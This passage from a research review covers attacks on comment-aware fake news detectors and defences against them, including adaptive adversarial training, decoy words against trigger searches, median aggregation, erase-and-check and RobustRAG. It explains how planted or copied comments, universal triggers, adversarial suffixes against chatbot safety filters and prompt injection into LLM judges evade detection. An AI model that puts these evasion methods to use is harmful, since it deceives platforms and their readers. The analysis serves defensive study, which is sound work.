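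To find its weaknesses, they test the detector on three validation sets, one for each type, and record two numbers. The accuracy a is the share of correct verdicts. The confidence q is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the detector gave to the correct labels. If it gave the correct label 0.9 on one story and 0.4 on another, q is √0.36, or 0.6. The vulnerability score is

s = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q),

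and each type's share of the comments in the next round is its value of s + 1 divided by the sum of the three values.

Here is one round with invented results.

| Type of comment | a | q | s | Share | Share of six comments | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact distortion | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 28.8% | 1.73 | 2 |
| Logical confusion | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 34.1% | 2.05 | 2 |
| Emotional manipulation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 37.1% | 2.23 | 2 |

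The detector makes four times as many errors on emotional manipulation as on fact distortion, but before rounding, their shares of the training comments differ by only 8 percentage points. Adding 1 to every score keeps every type in training, and it also removes most of the relative difference between the scores. Rounding removes the rest, because the rule rounds each type's share down to a whole number of comments (1, 2 and 2) and gives the leftover comment to the type with the largest fractional part, which here is fact distortion. The detector therefore trains on the same mixture as before.

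With six comments, the mixture changes only if the largest share exceeds the smallest by more than a sixth. In this example, the score for emotional manipulation would have to rise above 1.23. At 60% accuracy, that means a confidence of about 14%, which requires many wrong, very confident verdicts.

The score can also put the types in the wrong order. When a and q are both 0.5, s is 0.69, but when both are 0.2, s is only 0.50. A type of comment that misled the detector on four stories out of five would therefore get a smaller share than one that misled it on only half. This may not have happened in practice, since the average validation accuracies that Tong and colleagues report are between 59% and 90%.

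An earlier version of the method used a much steeper rule, with shares proportional to exp(5s) + 0.1. With the scores in the table, emotional manipulation would get 61% of the comments. Both versions have the same F1 scores after training on the two Weibo datasets, so there is no evidence here that the rule's steepness matters.

### How much CogniDir recovered

The table gives CogniDir's macro-F1 scores. The malicious test comments are the same before and after the special training, so the last two columns are directly comparable.

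| Dataset | Original comments, before training | Malicious comments, before training | Malicious comments, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |
| Weibo20 | 0.936 | 0.728 | 0.947 |
| RumourEval-19 | 0.822 | 0.552 | 0.812 |

The scores after training were consistent across three runs, with standard deviations of 0.011 to 0.015. GenFEND, one of the rival detectors, also improved with robust training, though less evenly. Its average score under attack rose from 0.577 to 0.862 on Weibo16, but only from 0.642 to 0.761 on Weibo20, where it had scored 0.889 without an attack.

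Tong and colleagues also report that CogniDir's training cut the mean attack success rate by 45%, to 11.6%, which implies a rate of about 21% before training. The rate was already 14.5% with no malicious comments, so those comments added less than 7 points on average, while the training removed more than 9. The training must therefore also have reduced errors that the malicious comments didn't cause. For example, if the tests replaced genuine comments with malicious ones, the detector may have learned to work without the genuine ones.

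### Shortcuts in the training comments

On Weibo20, the detector trained on malicious comments scored 0.011 higher with malicious comments than the detector without that training did with the original ones. This difference is about three of the 296 test stories and could be chance. The score on RumourEval-19 was also unexpectedly high when Qwen-32B alone wrote the comments for both training and testing, at 0.924 compared with 0.822 without an attack.

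Tong and colleagues suspect that the detector had partly learned Qwen's writing style, so they used three generators in the main experiments. The anomaly on RumourEval-19 then disappeared, which supports their explanation, though the test set has only 55 stories. Mixing generators makes such a shortcut harder to learn but does not rule it out, because the same three models, following the same prompt, wrote both the training and the test comments. Training on comments from two of the models and testing on comments from the third would be a simple check. The researchers acknowledge that they did not exhaustively test unseen language models and prompts.

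A detector could also learn a shortcut that would work even if every comment had a different style. Malicious comments cast doubt on true stories and tend to vouch for false ones, so the detector could do well by treating doubt as a sign that a story is true and support as a sign that it is false.

Suppose doubt appears in 20% of genuine comments under fake stories and 10% under real ones, and planted comments reverse these figures. If half the training comments are planted, doubt appears in 15% of the comments under both kinds of story, so the detector cannot use it to distinguish them. If all of them are planted, doubt becomes evidence that a story is true. CogniDir's rule gives all six places to malicious comments, so a detector trained on them could learn to treat doubt as a sign of truth.

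Such a detector would do well in the tests but badly on an ordinary thread, where sincere readers' objections to a false story would make the detector more likely to classify it as real. An attacker could exploit this by posting crude accusations under a false story. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test the trained detector on genuine comments, and none of the three scores they compare comes from such a test. Song and colleagues ran one, and their detector lost less than a point, so training on attacks does not necessarily reverse the effect of genuine replies on the verdict. However, their attacks added only one reply to each thread and left the genuine replies in place.

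### What the ablation adds

The ablation below removes parts of the earlier version of CogniDir one at a time to find out what each contributes. This version uses the steeper rule and has Qwen as its only generator. The scores are macro-F1 with malicious comments.

| Version | Weibo16 | Weibo20 | RumourEval-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.924 |
| Without the adaptive mixture | 0.568 | 0.634 | 0.284 |
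| Without fact distortion | 0.751 | 0.780 | 0.422 |
| Without logical confusion | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.415 |
| Without emotional manipulation | 0.728 | 0.785 | 0.425 |
| No adversarial training | 0.788 | 0.721 | 0.552 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that the adaptive mixture of attacks matters most. But on all three datasets, the version without it did worse than a detector with no adversarial training. Training on a fixed mixture of the right attacks should help at least a little, so that version probably either lacked something else too or came from a failed training run.

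The rows that leave out one type of comment are more informative. If the researchers removed that type from training but kept it in the tests, these rows show that the defence carries over badly to an unfamiliar kind of comment. Leaving out any one of the three types lowered performance by 0.16 to 0.22 on the Weibo datasets and by about 0.50 on RumourEval-19. On two of the datasets, training on two types gave worse results than training on none.

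The table's source contains errors, so these figures may be unreliable. For example, on Weibo20 without emotional manipulation, the F1 scores are 0.817 for real news and 0.784 for fake news. These scores imply an accuracy of about 80%, but the printed accuracy is 69%.

### Training replies to have equal influence

A developer can also train a detector to depend less on any single reply, without showing it malicious comments. *SINCon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to detectors that process a tree of replies. Similarly, spam filters with smaller, more even word weights are harder to defeat.

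SINCon ranks the posts in a thread by how many connections they have. It then makes two copies of the thread, one with the top 10% of posts masked and one with the bottom 10% masked. It trains the detector to represent both copies in nearly the same way as the full thread, and to represent different threads differently. Without the second requirement, the detector could satisfy the first by representing every thread identically.

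In the tests, GPT-3.5 wrote replies that were on the same broad topic as a rumour but as different from it in meaning as possible. The attack added these to the best-connected post and stopped when the verdict changed to "non-rumour" or after 50 replies. The threads averaged 1,111 posts on Twitter and 816 on Weibo, though a few very large threads raise these averages. The table gives accuracy under attack when the attacker used the target detector itself instead of a surrogate.

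| Detector | Twitter, normal training | Twitter, with SINCon | Weibo, normal training | Weibo, with SINCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN | 76.0% | 88.3% | 64.6% | 87.0% |
| GACL | 53.5% | 82.5% | 49.3% | 85.4% |
| GARD | 68.5% | 77.1% | 71.9% | 82.3% |

Across 18 combinations of attacker, target and dataset, SINCon raised accuracy under attack by an average of 16.6 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unattacked threads by 1.4 points. Part of the benefit comes from masking posts, regardless of which ones are masked. With BiGCN on Weibo, masking random posts raised accuracy under attack to 80.2%, more than two thirds of SINCon's gain, but accuracy without an attack fell to 84.3%, compared with 90.9% for SINCon.

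GACL's results with normal training also suggest that the choice of training attacks matters. Its designers had already used adversarial training to make it resist noise and hostile examples, but it had not learned to resist replies like these, and it was the least accurate of the three under this attack on both datasets.

SINCon may have a similar limit. It evens out the influence of well-connected and poorly connected posts, and Zhang and colleagues tested it against an attack that targets the well-connected ones. An attacker who knew about the defence could instead spread replies across the thread or concentrate on their wording. The researchers tested neither strategy and leave other types of attack to future work.

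### Attackers that change with the detector

The researchers report no test in which an attacker studies the trained CogniDir detector and writes new comments to fool it. The recovery to 0.945 was therefore measured only against attacks that were not adapted to its training.

*RADAR* (2026) describes training in which the attacker adapts to the detector, although it alters the article text and not the comments. A language model rewrites real news into false articles, and the detector, which can look up related information, explains in words what made each one suspicious. The attacker uses this feedback to improve the articles, the detector trains on the improved versions, and the cycle repeats. The researchers also tested the detector on fake news from an attacker that was not used in training, and they regard the result as initial evidence that the benefit extends beyond one generator. A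 detector that reads comments could be trained and tested in the same way.

In *Beyond Detection*, Chang, Song and colleagues (2023) object that retraining a whole detector takes too long and teaches it to recognise only the attacks in its training data. The objection about time is weak for detectors of this size, since Tong and colleagues trained and tested an earlier version of CogniDir in about six minutes on one graphics card, not counting the time to generate the comments. The second objection fits the evidence much better, particularly GACL's failure and the ablation.

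Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, that existing defences across the wider field mainly cover narrow attacks defined in advance, and that few directly address the reuse of real comments. Learning to recognise a language model's style does not help against copied comments. CopyCat could be used to test CogniDir and SINCon against them with few resources.

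## Defences placed around a trained classifier

A platform can also defend a classifier without training it on attacks. It can remove suspicious comments before they reach the classifier, limit how far a few comments can move the verdict, or make it harder for one person to post many. Most of these measures don't depend on a sample of attacks, so they avoid the main weakness of adversarial training. They have drawbacks, mostly because they also affect honest commenters.

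### Spelling and relevance filters

Le and colleagues tested a filter against Malcom and competing attacks on credibility classifiers. The filter removed any comment in which ScRNN, a neural spelling checker, found more than one suspicious word. It also used a topic model to measure each comment's relevance to the article, and removed comments that scored more than a small margin below the article's own headline. This second test is strict, because comments, unlike headlines, don't usually summarise the article.

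The success rates of HotFlip and TextBugger, which alter a word in a copied comment, fell by about 66% and 68%. Malcom remained the most successful attack on both datasets. Without its style module, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to "0.64%", which is probably a misprint for 0.64, or 64%, because the paper's tables give success rates as decimals. The style module therefore helps the comments pass a filter.

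About a third of the genuine comments that CopyCat had copied failed the spelling check, a higher proportion than for Malcom's comments. Such a filter can therefore increase the share of planted comments in a thread. For example, if a story has twelve genuine comments and four planted ones, and the filter removes a third of the genuine comments and none of the planted ones, the planted share rises from 25% to 33%. Le and colleagues measured how many comments the filter removed and how often the attacks still worked, but not how accurate the detectors were on ordinary threads after filtering.

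### Tests for machine authorship

A platform that expects attacks from Malcom in particular could train a classifier to detect the comments it generates. Le and colleagues trained a random forest on 91 features from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological and grammatical categories. The random forest distinguished Malcom's comments from human ones with 68% accuracy.

Le and colleagues take this to mean that the classifier would remove about 70% of Malcom's comments and 30% of the human ones. If a thread started with equal numbers of each, about 40 planted comments would remain for every 100 genuine ones. They conclude that the filtering would limit Malcom's success rate to about 80%. But in their tests with existing comments, Malcom succeeded *at least* 80% of the time at that ratio, so the figure is closer to a minimum than a maximum. They also inferred it from those tests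 instead of running the attack through the new classifier. An attacker could keep the numbers equal after filtering by posting seven comments for every three genuine ones.

More than 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, did little better than chance when Le and colleagues showed them comments on articles from PHEME.

| Task | Correct | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a comment by Malcom as machine-written | 61% | 46 |
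| Recognise a human comment as human | 58% | 56 |
| Pick out Malcom's comment from a pair | 54% | 120 |

None of these results differs significantly from the 50% expected from guessing, but the study was small. The 61% comes from 46 responses, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points and the true rate could be as high as 75%. The comparison of pairs had more responses, and its upper limit is about 63%.

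Le and colleagues estimate that moderators with this ability would remove 60% of the planted comments, and that Malcom would still succeed more than 80% of the time with the remaining 40%. This estimate overstates how much the moderators would help, because it ignores the genuine comments they would remove by mistake. At the rates in the table, they would leave up 39 of every 100 planted comments, but only 58 of every 100 genuine ones. A thread that started with equal numbers would still have 67 planted comments for every 100 genuine ones.

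Koren and colleagues report 99% accuracy in recognising synthetic comments, far above the random forest's 68%. Their abstract doesn't describe the classifier or the test, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. One possible reason is that their classifier learns from exact wording, which could reveal Malcom's narrow vocabulary better than 91 broad categories can. Very high accuracy is possible on short texts, since Go and colleagues' detector reached an F1 score of 98.5% on Korean comments that averaged 51 characters, whereas the common tool GPTZero needs at least 250 characters.

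If the 99% accuracy held in practice, the detector would make an excellent filter. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments are machine-written and the filter is right about 99% of each kind. It would flag 99 machine-written comments and 99 genuine ones, so half of its flags would be wrong. That would be a serious problem if the platform banned the accounts that posted the flagged comments. But if the platform only withheld those comments from the credibility classifier, the classifier would lose just 1% of its genuine evidence.

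The figure may not hold for newer attacks such as Ahmed and Spezzano's, in which a large language model writes the comments. A platform would have to keep retraining the filter as the attackers' models changed.

### Why copied comments get through

Even a perfect test for machine authorship can't catch reused human comments, because people wrote them. A copied comment contains the same slang, typing errors and turns of phrase as the comments around it, so the test should flag it about as often as any other human comment. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because catching half of the copied comments would also remove about half of the genuine ones. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors* describes the copies as "indistinguishable from the rest".

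The platform would have to look for something other than authorship. It could search for earlier copies of the same comment, but people often write identical short comments independently, and an attacker could change a few words. It could also measure how far each comment moves the verdict, as Koren and colleagues' attacker does, and ignore the most influential ones. But some honest comments should have a large influence, such as one that explains why a president has no power to do what the story claims. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors* mentions filtering comments by properties associated with attacks as future work.

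### Decoys for trigger searches

Unlike copied comments, universal triggers have to be found with a search, and a defender can predict what that search will look for. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) uses this predictability to set a trap for the attacker.

They first showed that triggers work on a credibility classifier, which Wallace and colleagues had suggested but not tested. They attacked a convolutional network that had been trained on more than 4,000 news articles and was 75% accurate. Adding a three-word trigger to the end of each article cut its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. The trigger made little difference to how readable 78 survey respondents found the articles.

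DARCY sets its trap in three steps:

1. The defender picks decoy words for each label. Good decoys pull a text strongly towards their label, and decoys for different labels have very different embeddings.
2. The defender adds the decoys for "real" to copies of fake articles, labels these copies "real", and does the reverse with the decoys for "fake". The classifier then trains on the copies together with the original articles.
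3. The defender trains a second network to recognise texts that contain decoys, using the output of the classifier's last layer.

The training loss in step 2 is

L = L_original + γ L_decoy,

where γ controls how strongly the classifier learns the decoys. A trigger search looks for the words that lower the attacker's loss most, and the decoys are now among the easiest such words to find. The search therefore tends to end at a decoy or at a word with a similar effect, and the second network raises an alarm when the attacker uses it. A simple search for the decoy words would miss those similar words.

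DARCY retrains the classifier, but the classifier's F1 score on unattacked texts generally stayed within about one percentage point of the original. Le, Park and Lee used film reviews and other general texts in their main experiments, which tested attackers with different levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker does | How well DARCY detects the triggers |
|---|---|
| Runs the usual search, unaware of the decoys | AUC of 99% in most cases, with under 1% false alarms on average |
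| Skips the 20 strongest candidates at each step | 2% to 88% detected with one decoy per label, 85% to 100% with five |
| Knows about the decoys and trains a copy of the second network | Almost none detected with one decoy per label, over 98% with ten or more |
| Has the second network itself | Detection falls sharply, however many decoys there are |

As the second row shows, an attacker who skips the most tempting words will often avoid one decoy but has trouble avoiding five. With five decoys, between 0.1% and 9.3% of ordinary texts caused false alarms, depending on the classifier and the dataset.

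A simpler defence sometimes worked better than DARCY but was less dependable. The defender runs the trigger search on its own classifier several times and trains a network to recognise the triggers it finds. Against attackers who skipped the strongest candidate triggers, this defence caught 95% of the triggers for BERT on one set of film reviews, compared with 85% for DARCY with five decoys, at almost the same rate of false alarms. For a recurrent network on another set of reviews, it caught only 36%, compared with DARCY's 89%.

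On the fake news classifier, DARCY with three decoys detected up to 99% of the triggers. Le, Park and Lee don't give the false alarm rate for this test, and the classifier's input was articles without comments. The result supports using DARCY against publishers who add a trigger to their own articles, but not yet against planted comments.

DARCY's larger limitation is that it only catches attackers whose search for triggers leads them to the decoys. CopyCat and the language models that wrote Tong and colleagues' comments don't search for triggers. Malcom uses a classifier's gradients, but Le, Park and Lee leave attacks of that kind to future work. An attacker could also search for triggers on a surrogate model trained on public data, which would contain no decoys. In Le, Park and Lee's black-box test, the attacker copied the target by querying it, so the copy inherited some of the decoys,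 and even then DARCY's results were mixed. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) describes a trigger search designed to evade the second network.

### Replacing the mean with a median

Filters and decoys have to recognise an attack. A platform can instead combine the comments in a way that limits how much a minority of them can change the verdict, whoever wrote them. In the earlier averaging example, a detector computed its log-odds of "fake" as 1 plus twice the mean comment score, and four genuine comments each scored +0.5. The next table compares the mean with a median when the attacker adds comments that score −3. Positive log-odds mean the verdict is still "fake".

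| Planted comments | Log-odds with the mean | Log-odds with the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

With the median, the first three planted comments don't change the verdict, because the middle value is still one of the genuine scores. The fourth changes it by moving the median halfway between −3 and +0.5. In a thread with 100 genuine comments like these, the attacker would need 100 planted comments instead of 41.

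Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, measure this kind of resistance with the breakdown point, the smallest share of planted inputs that can push a result arbitrarily far. For N genuine inputs, the breakdown point of the mean is 1/(N + 1), since one planted value is enough if it is sufficiently extreme. For the median it is 1/2, the highest possible value, because no rule can identify the genuine group once the two groups are equal in number. A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging, lies in between.

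An attack too small to reach the breakdown point of one half can still have an effect. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) explains that the median is then only certain to stay within the range of the genuine values. That range can be wide, because genuine comments disagree. Suppose the four genuine comments score −0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.8, which gives the same mean and median as before. Three planted comments now lower the median to −0.8 and the log-odds to −0.6, so the article passes as real.

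The planted comments don't need to be extreme to move the median. Three comments at −1 would move it as far as three at −3, whereas under the mean, three at −1 would leave the log-odds at +0.71. In this case the median makes the attack easier, because it can be shifted by enough mild comments, which are also harder to spot. The median protects best when honest readers mostly agree and the attacker relies on a few very influential comments.

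The median also suppresses honest comments that are in the minority. Suppose a fake story is so well written that the article contributes −0.5, nine readers leave mildly trusting comments that score −0.2 each, and a tenth leaves a comment that shows the story is impossible and scores +5. The log-odds are +0.14 with the mean, so the detector catches the story, but −0.9 with the median, so the detector misses it. The median gives no protection when the planted comment is the only one, as in Malcom's main tests.

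The median has so far only been proposed for comment-aware detectors. Chen, Li and colleagues tested it on networks of scientific papers linked by citations, where a program sorts each paper by subject using its neighbours. With ordinary averaging, adding one well-chosen link changed the label of about 80% of the papers in one collection and 85% in another. They report that medians and trimmed means resisted attacks better than existing defences without losing accuracy. But papers tend to cite others on the same subject, so their neighbours probably agree more than commenters do. A detector that combines comments as vectors would take the median of each number in the vectors separately, and its final layer would probably need retraining.

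### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, offer a guarantee that holds for any appended text up to a fixed length. They built their procedure, erase-and-check, for chatbots. The attacker in their case adds text to a harmful request so that a safety filter will let it through. For text added at the end, the procedure works as follows:

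1. The filter checks the whole prompt.
2. A program deletes the last token and the filter checks what is left. This repeats until the program has deleted d tokens.
3. If the filter judges any of these versions harmful, the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the versions is exactly the original request. If the filter flags the original as harmful, the procedure will therefore always catch the attacked version, whatever text was added and however much the attacker knows. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the procedure was certain to catch 92% of the harmful prompts, and it passed 97% of the safe ones when d was 20. With a small classifier trained for the task, the figures were 100% and 98%.

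Applied to news, the same argument would protect against promotion. Erase-and-check labels a story "fake" if the classifier gives that label to any version of it, so a planted comment can't rescue a fake story that the classifier catches once the comment is erased. The guarantee doesn't cover demotion. Kumar and colleagues see little reason for anyone to make a safe prompt look harmful, but plenty of people might want a true story to look fake. Erase-and-check would help them, because they need only one version to be labelled "fake". Honest readers who vouch for a true story couldn't correct a false alarm either, because the version without their comments would still be labelled "fake".

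The procedure needs many more runs of the filter when the attacker can add text anywhere. Checking for up to d tokens added at the end takes d + 1 runs, or 21 for 20 tokens. Checking for a single block anywhere in a text of n tokens takes about n × d runs, which is 15,000 for a thread of 500 tokens and a block of up to 30. If the attacker can scatter single tokens through the text, the number of runs grows exponentially with d. Even with short prompts and the small classifier, allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt on a graphics card.

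Deleting whole comments would suit a comment section better. If up to three comments may be planted, the classifier would have to check 176 versions of a ten-comment thread and 166,751 versions of a 100-comment thread. Kumar and colleagues describe faster variants that check only some of the versions. One checked 30% and still detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts, but it gives no guarantee.

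False alarms are probably a bigger obstacle than computing time, because each extra version gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If a classifier wrongly labelled 1% of true stories "fake" and its errors on the 21 versions were independent, the defence would mislabel 19% of true stories. In practice the versions are so similar that the errors are not independent, which helps explain why 97% of the safe prompts still passed. But the credibility classifiers in Le and colleagues' study were wrong about 22% to 39% of articles before any attack. Taking the most suspicious of many verdicts from such a classifier could label a large share of true stories fake. Kumar and colleagues tested the defence only on harmful and safe prompts, so using it on news is also a proposal.

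### Checks on accounts

A median protects a thread only if the attacker can't easily outnumber the honest readers. Someone who can open a hundred accounts can easily plant as many comments as there are genuine ones. Le and colleagues suggest, but did not test, letting only users with a verified identity comment or using a program that finds fake accounts.

Identity checks would make large campaigns more expensive, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who needs only one comment on a new story and posts it from a personal account. They also wouldn't stop paid crowd workers, who are real people and could pass the checks. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023) models an attack by bots, "cyborgs" (partly automated accounts) and crowd workers, and rates crowd workers as expensive but highly influential. The attack in that study adds links between users and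 news posts instead of writing comments, but an attacker could also hire people to post comments.

Programs that detect fake accounts raise false alarms, which also complicated the search for influence accounts on Naver. A milder option is to let everyone comment but give the classifier only one comment per account, or only comments from accounts that have existed for some time. Honest newcomers would lose little, because other readers would still see their comments. An attacker could still prepare accounts in advance.

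Le and colleagues also suggest that platforms build private training datasets and rely less on public ones such as GossipCop. An attacker's surrogate model would then have less in common with the target, so attacks developed on the surrogate should transfer less well. They concede that using less public data could also leave the platform with fewer training examples, and they didn't measure either effect.

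### Separating comments from instructions

A language model that judges credibility needs protection from comments that contain instructions. The operator can put markers around the comments and tell the model to treat everything between them as material to assess, not as instructions to follow. This may reduce prompt injection, but the model can still follow instructions inside the markers.

Even perfect separation would stop only instructions. In Tong and colleagues' tests, comments could mislead Qwen2.5-32B without containing instructions, and a model that uses comments as evidence has to take their content into account.

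Separating the comments from one another partly addresses both problems. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for systems that answer questions from retrieved web passages. Its defence, RobustRAG, splits the passages into groups and has the language model answer from each group separately. In one version, a program then extracts keywords from the answers, counts each keyword only once per answer, and gives the model the most frequent ones to write a final answer. A planted passage, whether it contains false evidence or an instruction, can directly affect only the answer from its own group.

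On one set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack, compared with 69% for the undefended system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote, provided that the number of planted passages stayed within a fixed limit, which was one in ten in their main tests. In tests with actual attacks, the success rates of false evidence and prompt injection each fell from over 90% to about 10%.

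A credibility classifier has only two possible answers, so it could use a simple majority vote. The model would read the article with one group of comments at a time, and the most common verdict would be final. Suppose ten comments are split into five groups and all five verdicts are "fake". Two planted comments can change at most two verdicts, which isn't enough to reverse the result, but three in different groups can be. The operator would have to run the model five times instead of once, and the model could no longer connect a claim in one group with a rebuttal in another.

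Xiang and colleagues point out that no such method can work unless useful genuine passages outnumber the malicious ones. They consider this realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. It is much less realistic for comments under a news story, where anyone can add more and many genuine comments contain no useful information. Their experiments covered question answering and writing biographies, so the method's effect on credibility verdicts is untested.
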